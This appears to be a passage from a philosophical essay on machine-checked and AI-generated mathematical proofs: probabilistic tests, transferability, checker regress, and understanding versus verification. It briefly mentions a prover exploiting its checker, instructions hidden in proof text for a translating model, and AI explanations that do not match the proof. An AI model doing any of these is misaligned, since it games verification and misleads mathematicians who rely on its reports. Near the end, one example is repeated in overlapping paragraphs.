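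The prover's record still makes some difference, but a poor prover whose proofs are checked is far safer than a good one whose proofs are not. This account gives no support to the manuscript. It best explains why Ruth can ignore the source of the formal proof, as long as the prover has not found a way to exploit the checker. It does not explain why she should trust the checker. She has to base that trust on the checker's record, on the people who have studied it, or on Burge's entitlement.

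### Probabilistic proofs

If a low enough risk of error were all that mattered, mathematicians should accept some arguments that they refuse to publish as proofs. The usual example is the Miller-Rabin test for prime numbers.

To test 91, pick a number a from 1 to 90, raise it to the 45th power and find the remainder on division by 91. If 91 were prime, a^90 would leave remainder 1, and the only numbers whose squares leave remainder 1 would be those that leave remainder 1 or 90 themselves. So a^45 would have to leave 1 or 90. For a = 2 it leaves 57, which proves that 91 is composite. For a = 10 it leaves 90, so this choice reveals nothing. Of the 90 possible choices, 18 reveal nothing. (For some numbers the test also involves repeated squaring.)

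Rabin proved in 1980 that for any odd composite number, at most a quarter of the choices fail to reveal that it is composite. With k random choices, such a number therefore passes with probability at most 1/4^k, which is about one in a trillion for k = 20.

The chance that a number is composite, given that it passed, is a different figure. Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, shows that after k rounds it is at most 1/4^k multiplied by the odds, before the test, against the number being prime. About one in 1,150 odd numbers with a thousand digits is prime, so if a randomly chosen number of this kind passes 20 rounds, the chance that it is composite is at most about one in a billion.

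Don Fallis argued in a series of papers from 1997 that mathematicians have no good reason to reject such a result, given what they do accept. He considered several reasons they might give:

- A proof gives certainty. But nobody is certain of very long proofs. The classification of finite simple groups takes up about 10,000 pages, and no one person has been able to follow all of it.
- A proof carries less risk of error. But one can make the test as reliable as one likes, and long proofs often contain mistakes.
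- A proof gives certainty provided that nobody made a mistake, whereas the test can go wrong through bad luck alone. But mathematicians publish proofs with gaps, which do not guarantee the conclusion as written. Gödel only sketched the proof of his second incompleteness theorem.
- A proof gives a priori knowledge. But long calculations rely on paper or computers to preserve intermediate results, as the test does.

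Shipman (1998), in *Probabilistic proofs*, quotes another suggestion from Fallis, that mathematicians could learn by experience that a probabilistic method is reliable, as scientists do with laboratory procedures, even without a conventional proof that it works.

### Transferability

Easwaran accepts all of Fallis's replies for the sake of argument and proposes a different reason, based on transferability. A proof is transferable if a relevant expert will become convinced "just by consideration of each of the steps", without having to trust the author about anything.

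The prime test lacks this property. A dishonest author could publish all 18 choices of a that fail to expose 91 as composite. Each calculation would be correct, and a reader who believed the choices were random would put the chance of a composite number passing at less than one in 68 billion. Only the author knows how she made her choices, so the reader has to take her word for it. Tom had the same problem with the record of somebody else's conversation with a prover.

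Journals could require everyone to use the same list of choices, perhaps taken from the digits of π, but an author who can use any prime from a large set could then search for a composite number that passes the test with that list. A reader can also rerun the test with her own random numbers. Easwaran says this makes the result reproducible, like an experiment, but that she is then relying on a new set of steps instead of the author's.

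Miller's version of the test may now be a better solution, because it makes no random choices and gives a certain answer if the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true. A reader would no longer have to trust the author's random numbers, but she would be relying on Alpöge's proof, which nobody has read.

Hamami's *Probabilistic Proofs, Lottery Propositions, and Mathematical Knowledge* offers another reason to reject probabilistic proofs. If I hold one ticket in a fair lottery with a million tickets, it will very probably lose, but many philosophers would say that before the draw I do not know it will lose. Easwaran had already pointed out that I would have exactly the same evidence if my ticket were the winner, whereas a composite number would almost certainly have failed the test. That seems to me a good reason to treat the two cases differently, though it does not show that passing the test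 gives knowledge.

Easwaran's transferability condition faces two objections. D'Alessandro (2023), in *Transferable and fixable proofs*, points out that mathematicians also seem to accept some proofs with non-trivial mistakes if experts can repair them, even though an expert who considered every step of such a proof would not be convinced. Fallis, in *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians*, agrees that the community's goals matter, but argues that transferability does not explain why mathematicians reject probabilistic proofs completely.

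Easwaran regards transferability as a virtue for a community. It lets others recheck old results without recognising anyone's special authority, but it has no bearing on what the author should believe. Somebody who runs 20 honest rounds therefore has excellent grounds for believing that a number is prime, even if a journal is right to ask for more.

He calls computer proofs a borderline case, and so are machine-made formal proofs. No expert will be convinced by considering 17 million lines one at a time. But the reader has the same steps as the author, can examine any of them, and does not have to trust the author about where they came from. A formal proof therefore keeps the main benefit of transferability, as long as the reader is willing to let a computer check the steps.

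### Hume's argument about doubt

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume argued that even a proof we have checked ourselves gives only probability. The rules of mathematics may be certain, but people sometimes misapply them, so our confidence in a proof should depend on how reliable we are at checking. Our judgement of our own reliability can also be wrong, and so can our judgement of that judgement. Hume claimed that each new doubt weakens our belief in the proof until none is left.

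If each doubt left 99% of the previous confidence, then after 69 doubts Ruth's confidence would be below 50%, and after 459 it would be below 1%. (Hume did not think people really reason like this. He believed that human nature stops them.)

The calculation goes wrong at the second doubt. Suppose Ruth thinks she judges proofs correctly 99% of the time, but is only 90% sure of that figure. Hume's method gives 0.9 × 0.99, or 89.1%. This treats the other 10% as though she would then always be wrong. If her rate might instead be 95%, her confidence should be

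0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.986.

The second doubt has lowered her confidence by less than half a percentage point. A doubt about her reliability need not lower her confidence at all, because she may have underestimated herself. If her reliability is equally likely to be 98.5% or 99.5%, the average is still 99%.

Her confidence can survive an endless series of doubts, even if each one lowers it. If the first doubt removes 1% of her confidence, the second 0.1% of what remains, the third 0.01%, and so on, she will keep about 98.9% of the confidence she started with. Hume's conclusion follows only if the later doubts stay large, and he gives no reason to think they do.

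His first step still holds, though. Ruth should be no more confident in a proof than the reliability of the checking warrants, whether she or a kernel checked it.

### Who checks the checker?

The worry about checkers is similar. If Ruth needs to verify the kernel, the compiler and the processor before relying on them, she will never finish, because whatever she uses to verify them will need verifying too.

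This demand would rule out far more than computer proofs. When Ruth reads a proof herself, she relies on her eyes, her memory and her grasp of logic, and she could not verify all of them without using some of them. Lewis Carroll showed in 1895 that the difficulty affects even a single step of reasoning. Suppose someone accepts A and accepts that A implies B, but will not conclude B until we justify the step. We can add the premise that if A is true and A implies B, then B is true. They can accept that too and still ask why B follows from the three premises. However many premises we add, at some point they have to take the step without further justification.

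So everyone who knows anything relies on some method without having verified it first. Burge's account of when this is acceptable seems the most reasonable. He holds that we may rely on a source that does what our own reasoning does until we have a specific reason to doubt it. A report of a kernel bug is such a reason, and the response is to repair the bug and check the proof again. The mere possibility of an error somewhere does not require this kind of response.

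The checks also need not form a single chain. Two separate kernels can support the same proof without either verifying the other.

Yu and Jia, who raise the regress as an objection to machine-checked proofs, propose that everyone who relies on a proof should receive a version short enough for them to check, with cryptographic hashes in place of the omitted parts. This could help people navigate a long proof, but it doesn't stop the regress, because a hash can show that nobody has altered the omitted parts but not that they are correct.

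Ruth still needs a reason to accept the kernel's rules. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, argue that logicians designed formal systems to capture reasoning that mathematicians already accepted. On their view, an ordinary proof's power to justify belief does not come from the existence of a formal version. They oppose philosophers such as Jeremy Avigad, who holds that judging an ordinary proof correct amounts to judging that a formal one exists. Either way, the kernel applies the rule for inferring "q" from "p and q" millions of times, and Ruth can accept that rule because she makes the same step in her own reasoning.

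### Can a language model's proof ever justify belief?

In *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics* (2025), Tanswell and Berg argue that proofs from language models can never give properly mathematical justification, however reliable the models become. They accept that a reliable model could give people another kind of justification, like that provided by an expert's word or a probabilistic test. They give three main arguments.

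The first argument adapts a puzzle about rules that Saul Kripke found in Ludwig Wittgenstein's work. A model learns from finitely many examples, and any finite set of examples fits many different patterns, so no amount of past success can rule out that the model learned the wrong one. A model that seems to have learned addition might have learned a rule that differs from it only for sums above some enormous number. Or it could treat 2 + 2 as 4 everywhere except on line 1,389 of a proof.

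One objection is that people also learn from finitely many examples. Tanswell and Berg answer that people share a biology and a culture, and that long experience shows they rarely diverge in this way. Language models are more like an alien intelligence, and have already behaved strangely and unpredictably.

Their second argument is that people are bad at watching for a machine's mistakes, and get worse as the mistakes become rarer. They borrow the writer Cory Doctorow's term "reverse centaur" for an arrangement in which the machine does the creative work and a person checks it. Mathematicians often judge a proof by its overall idea and assume that a colleague has written the routine parts in good faith, but a model can make errors anywhere, in prose that sounds authoritative.

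First Proof's second batch partly supports this, since even a correct solution could be hard to check. But the weak points tended to be in the hard steps, where an experienced referee would look first. Even if the checking is hard, when a mathematician follows every step of a model's twelve-page proof and sees that each is valid, her reason for believing the theorem is the proof itself. This is true even though the model's training affects how likely she is to have missed an error.

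The third argument concerns using a language model to translate an ordinary proof into a formal language that a computer can check. If the computer rejects the translation, the fault may lie in the translation. If it accepts, the model may have made the theorem trivial or added an assumption. An author could also hide instructions to the model in the text. Someone then has to inspect the formal version, so the problem of human checking returns. Meta's textbook translations show that mistranslation is a real danger.

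The strongest answer is to have a person state the theorem before the model begins. Tanswell and Berg quote the computer scientist Talia Ringer, who says that a model's unreliability does not matter if it writes formal proofs of theorems "we have already stated". Tanswell and Berg's reply discusses the translation of informal proofs, which is a different task. When the statement is fixed, the definitions in the library determine what symbols such as "plus" mean, regardless of how the model uses them. If the model writes 2 + 2 = 5 on line 1,389, the kernel will reject the line. Alpöge's proof meets this condition because Mathlib already contained the statement of the Riemann hypothesis.

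Tanswell and Berg could fall back on Tymoczko's position that no computer check gives properly mathematical justification. They do say that introducing a machine changes the kind of justification, because somebody can subvert a machine. But this objection would apply equally to Gonthier's proof of the four-colour theorem, which no language model helped to write, so it would not be specific to language models.

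They could also insist that a person must be able to survey the proof. Nobody has yet surveyed either of the formal proofs of the Riemann hypothesis, so by that standard its justification is not yet properly mathematical. The classification of finite simple groups also fails that standard for any one mathematician, although people wrote every page of its proof. But if Rubinstein or somebody else rewrites the argument for the Riemann hypothesis so that specialists can follow it from beginning to end, they will have the traditional kind of justification, even though a language model found most of the proof.

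## Knowing that a theorem is true without knowing why

The first few odd numbers always add up to a square: 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, and 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. Algebra proves it. If the first n odd numbers add up to n², adding the next one, 2n + 1, gives n² + 2n + 1, which is (n + 1)². Someone can check this and still wonder what odd numbers have to do with squares. The connection becomes clear if we arrange n² dots in a square, because adding a row and a column takes exactly 2n + 1 more dots.

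In the literature, understanding a result usually means grasping why it holds, being able to explain it, and being able to reuse the method. For example, enlarging a cube of n³ blocks by one layer on three sides takes 3n² + 3n + 1 more blocks, and a person who sees this understands why 1 + 7 + 19 + 37 equals 4³. Hadari and Koberda (2026), in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, define mathematical understanding as a grasp of how ideas depend on one another that is clear enough for a person to question them usefully. They use "knowledge" for the results available to mathematicians, together with the arguments and evidence for them.

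### How belief and understanding came apart

Someone who read a proof closely enough to believe it usually also learned something about why the theorem was true, because the steps that convinced them also helped explain it. Authors could rarely write a proof without understanding it. Gamburd (2026) observes in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* that publishing a proof therefore announced the result, identified who had contributed, and showed that somebody understood it.

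Machine checking can justify belief in a theorem without explaining why it is true, because a kernel checks a proof only by applying rules. Hadari and Koberda ask what mathematicians would gain if the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the Riemann hypothesis. They could state their grounds for accepting the theorem, but explaining why the argument works would be a separate task.

In September a journal asked one of the two authors for a quick opinion on a paper, and he came to suspect that an AI system had written all of it. He had no particular doubts about its correctness, but he could no longer presume, as he would have a year earlier, that a person had thought the results through.

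### The Robbins conjecture

Length is not the only thing that makes a proof hard to understand. In 1933 Edward Huntington showed that three equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Two of them allow terms to be added in any order and grouping. Herbert Robbins asked whether this equation could replace the third:

n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

Here + stands for "or" and n for "not". The equation is true in Boolean algebra, since its left side means "(x or y) and (x or not y)", which is equivalent to x. Robbins, Huntington and Alfred Tarski could not determine whether the three equations imply all the rest of Boolean algebra. In October 1996 William McCune's program EQP found a proof that they do, after about eight days of computing.

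Steve Winker had already shown that it was enough to find two elements c and d with c + d = c. EQP derived such a pair in about a dozen lines, each of which comes from earlier ones by substitution. If we write 2x for x + x and 3x for x + x + x, the last step combines two equations:

- n(n(n(n(3x) + x) + n(3x) + 2x) + n(3x)) = n(n(3x) + x) + 2x
- n(n(n(n(3x) + x) + n(3x) + 2x) + n(3x)) = 2x

The left sides are identical, so the right sides are equal, and c = 2x and d = n(n(3x) + x) are the required pair. Anyone who can match brackets can check this, but the proof gives no reason to start from 3x. The mathematician Louis Kauffman later redrew the argument with nested boxes in place of n to make it easier for people to follow.

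A more recent case is the Jacobian conjecture, the claim that a map given by polynomials has a polynomial inverse whenever a certain determinant built from its derivatives is a non-zero constant. On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions, found with help from Claude. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, verified it in Isabelle in an entry dated the next day. Explaining the counterexample took longer. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, use simple properties to explain which combinations of variables appear in it, but say that explaining their coefficients is still an open problem.

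### The case that this is a serious loss

In a 1999 essay, the philosopher Yehuda Rav imagined a machine, PYTHIAGORA, that could decide whether any mathematical statement is true (recounted in Enayat, 2026, *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*). No such machine can exist, because truth in arithmetic is undecidable, but Rav thought it would be a disaster for mathematics if it did. People develop new concepts and methods while they look for proofs, and they would stop looking if they could just ask for the answer. A theorem states the conclusion of this work but leaves out most of what people learned from it.

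Unlike Rav's machine, today's AI systems can supply proofs, which people can search for methods. His objection applies best to a proof that nobody can learn from.

William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal, made a similar argument in 1994. He thought the controversy over Appel and Haken's proof came from people's desire to understand why four colours are enough, and had little to do with doubts about the proof's correctness. He compared these people to beginners with a computer who print out the first 10,000 primes and then find they did not really want a list.

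Gamburd ranks proofs on a staircase, with higher steps for proofs that people have followed less fully. Appel and Haken's proof and Hales's formal proof are partway up, but people devised their strategies and could explain them. The Navier–Stokes proof is higher because a machine assembled its strategy and, as far as Gamburd knew in September, nobody had read the whole paper. He expects the next step to be proofs that no person could understand in a lifetime. AI systems are trained using proof checkers, with rewards for valid proofs whether or not anyone can read them.

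Alpöge's 17 million lines looked like an example of that next step when he released them in November. But Anthropic's much shorter proof and Michael Rubinstein's outline followed within eight days, so a proof that nobody can read may have a more readable version.

Three mathematicians who tried to read the Navier–Stokes paper thought its proof was probably correct but criticized the paper, speaking only two weeks after the announcement. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard says it has been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University says it does not show which parts are important and which are routine, though he thinks it could help the field after "some serious re-writing". Tristan Buckmaster, who had been competing with OpenAI on the problem, calls it "terribly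 written", but says his own rushed paper is not well written either.

### Is correctness necessary or sufficient?

Weatherall and Wolfson argue that correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to have epistemic value. They call a proof correct if someone could translate it into a formal one. A proof has epistemic value, in their sense, if it does what mathematicians want from a proof, which includes helping them understand the subject.

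They say correctness is not sufficient, because a correct proof may establish something that interests nobody, or may not show why its conclusion is true. They argue that it is not necessary either, because mistakes can be productive. Henri Poincaré claimed that a certain way of counting holes was enough to recognise a three-dimensional sphere. He then found a shape that passes this test but is not a sphere, and the corrected question became the Poincaré conjecture. Work on that conjecture and its generalisations led to three Fields Medals, and a fourth that Grigori Perelman declined.

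Their thesis is convincing if epistemic value is this broad, but it does not make verification less important. They accept that satisfactory justification ultimately requires correct arguments. And Poincaré's mistake was productive largely because he discovered it. If he had kept believing his claim, he would have had no reason to ask the corrected question.

They also say that a proof no mathematician can understand contributes nothing to what mathematicians are doing. That seems too strong, because mathematicians can use a theorem to prove others without understanding its proof.

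### The case for having the answer first

People who use a theorem often need to know only that it is true. An engineer choosing primes for an encryption system needs to know that they are prime, but knowing why would not make the system more secure. Researchers who know that a conjecture is true can stop looking for counterexamples and rely on it in other proofs. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the Navier–Stokes problem, told Quanta Magazine that he was "thrilled" somebody had solved it.

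A proof can also come before a much better explanation. In 1824 Niels Henrik Abel proved that no formula using only arithmetic and roots solves every equation of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois then developed a theory that explains which equations have such solutions. *Will AI kill us all* (2026) notes that mathematicians have essentially forgotten Abel's proof, while Galois's framework transformed algebra, and uses this to argue that understanding matters more than proof.

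Formal checking can help mathematicians understand why a proof works. In December 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for a formal proof of one of his own theorems because he was not completely sure of his argument. Volunteers checked the hardest part in Lean within about six months. Scholze said that when he proposed the project he had not understood why the argument worked, and that watching the volunteers break it into small steps showed him the main idea.

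Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, makes a more general argument in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that what counts as understanding has changed before. For example, no individual can fully absorb the classification of finite simple groups. He thinks a "village of mathematicians" may have to interpret an AI system's results together, as they already do with some results by humans.

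These examples show that understanding can follow, but not that it usually will. Galois and Scholze had strong reasons to keep thinking about their problems. Mathematicians give most of the credit to whoever solves a problem first, so people may have little reason to spend months explaining a proof that a machine has already found.

### Proof digestion

Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, argues that mathematicians should give less credit for generating proofs and more for "digesting" them, which means explaining them, refereeing them and working them into the rest of the subject. He describes five stages in solving a problem:

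1. Somebody finds a proof.
2. Somebody verifies it.
3. Somebody explains it clearly.
4. Other mathematicians accept it and use its ideas.
5. The result becomes part of the standard theory, often with a better proof.

AI speeds up the early stages most, so Tao expects proofs to accumulate faster than people can absorb them. He considers the last stage the most valuable. It also supplies much of the training material for AI systems, in the form of theories that people have spent centuries improving.

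He has tried to digest some machine-made results himself. The day after Alpöge's announcement, he published *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) on his blog, What's new. He begins by explaining that the condition on the determinant means the map has an inverse near every point. A counterexample is therefore a polynomial map that one can undo near every point but not as a whole. In August he posted another piece, listed on What's new (2026) as "a partial digestion" of a counterexample to a different conjecture.

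Tao suggests that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He regards a proof that nobody can explain as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it. Under this rule, Alpöge should not have published his proof in November, but releasing the code let others certify the theorem and start explaining it. A better rule might let people release such proofs as data but reserve journal publication and most of the credit for those who can explain them.

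### Can AI systems write the explanations?

*Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (March 2026) suggests that where a paper now has a phrase such as "by standard arguments", a reader could ask a language model for a justification that people can read and a computer can check.

Tao and First Proof's referees both found that AI-written proofs have so far given too much detail on trivial points and too little on the interesting ones. Tao also warns that a proof can be too polished. When a person writes a proof, an apology or an unusually careful lemma often shows where the author struggled, so the reader knows where to slow down. A machine may make the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones.

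Asking an AI for a different style of proof may not be enough. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares AI and human proofs of propositions in Euclid's *Elements* by what each proof cites. Proofs from different AI runs were nearly twice as similar to each other as to the human proofs, and changing the prompt made little difference. The AI proofs may organise the material differently from how people do, though this does not show that they were less clear.

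The main problem is that a kernel checks the formal proof but not the commentary, so a machine could write a fluent explanation that does not match the proof. Some passages of the Navier–Stokes paper, for example, did not match the Lean code. But the reader can use the kernel to test parts of the explanation. If, according to the explanation, an assumption matters only in the third step, she can remove it from the file and see which steps fail.

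She should also test her own understanding. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips. The ratings fell after they had to write out how the devices worked. Tao's requirement that authors give a talk would expose the same kind of overconfidence about a proof.

### Two public statements

On 2 June 2026, mathematicians and other scholars published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed. They say that proofs give both the highest degree of certainty and an understanding of why conclusions are true, and that AI threatens both. In their view, plausible but wrong arguments put pressure on refereeing, and automation could permanently destroy some of the field's broader understanding. They want human authors to remain responsible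 for correctness, and suggest that professional organisations might require human descriptions of the central arguments in machine-made proofs, and formal verification where appropriate.

In August the executive committee of the European Mathematical Society acknowledged a wide range of views on the declaration, including among its own members.

Twenty-five Fields medallists published a sharper statement on 11 September, three days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement. They wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for "conceptual understanding and insight", according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026). They called the goals of AI companies and mathematicians "severely misaligned". Vedomosti's *Ведущие математики мира заявили об опасности ИИ для науки* (2026) reports that they also warned that companies often rush to announce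 solutions, leaving no time to explain them properly or draw out new methods.

The medallists did not deny that AI systems solve major problems. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen* that Tao, who signed the statement, acknowledged that they had written it within a week and without the wide consultation behind the Leiden Declaration. Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, published his reasons for not signing. The medallists make a strong case that a count of solved problems is a poor measure of progress. The Leiden group's request for a human description is easier to act on, because an editor can ask for one with each paper.

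### How understanding helps with verification

Understanding a proof can reveal a mistake in the theorem's statement that Lean's kernel would not catch. Suppose somebody wants to study infinite sequences of positive whole numbers in which each term is more than twice the one before, but mistakenly writes in Lean that each term is more than twice the one after. An AI system then proves that every such sequence contains infinitely many primes. The kernel accepts the proof because positive whole numbers cannot keep decreasing forever, so no such sequence exists and the claim is trivially true. A reader who understood the proof would see that it relies on this, and could then find the mistake.

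The kernel accepts the proof because no such sequences exist. Their terms would have to get smaller forever, which positive whole numbers cannot do, so any claim about all of these sequences is true. A reader who asks how the proof works will learn this at once and notice the mistake. The intended claim is false, since the sequence 4, 10, 22, 46 and so on, in which each term is two more than twice the previous one, contains only even numbers above 2.

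Yuri Manin, quoted by Weatherall and Wolfson, wrote that the hardest part of checking a proof is usually working out what the author means, because flaws are easier to detect once the definitions are precise. A proof assistant's kernel checks the argument for flaws but doesn't work out what the author means.

A specialist can also check whether an argument would also prove something known to be false. In 1936 Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn described a function that has a symmetry like the zeta function's but is not a product over the primes. Some of its zeros violate the pattern that the Riemann hypothesis predicts for the zeta function. A proof of the hypothesis that used only the symmetry would apply to this function too, and its conclusion would be false. A reader who knows this can reject such a proof without a computer, and if a kernel had accepted it, she would have good reason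 to suspect a bug.

Understanding also helps when a proof fails. A kernel can show that a step is invalid, but not whether the idea behind it is worth saving. When Percy Heawood found the gap in Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem, he saw that the same method still proved five colours are enough. But a clear idea can make readers less careful. Kempe's argument was easy to follow, which may be why its gap went unnoticed for so long.
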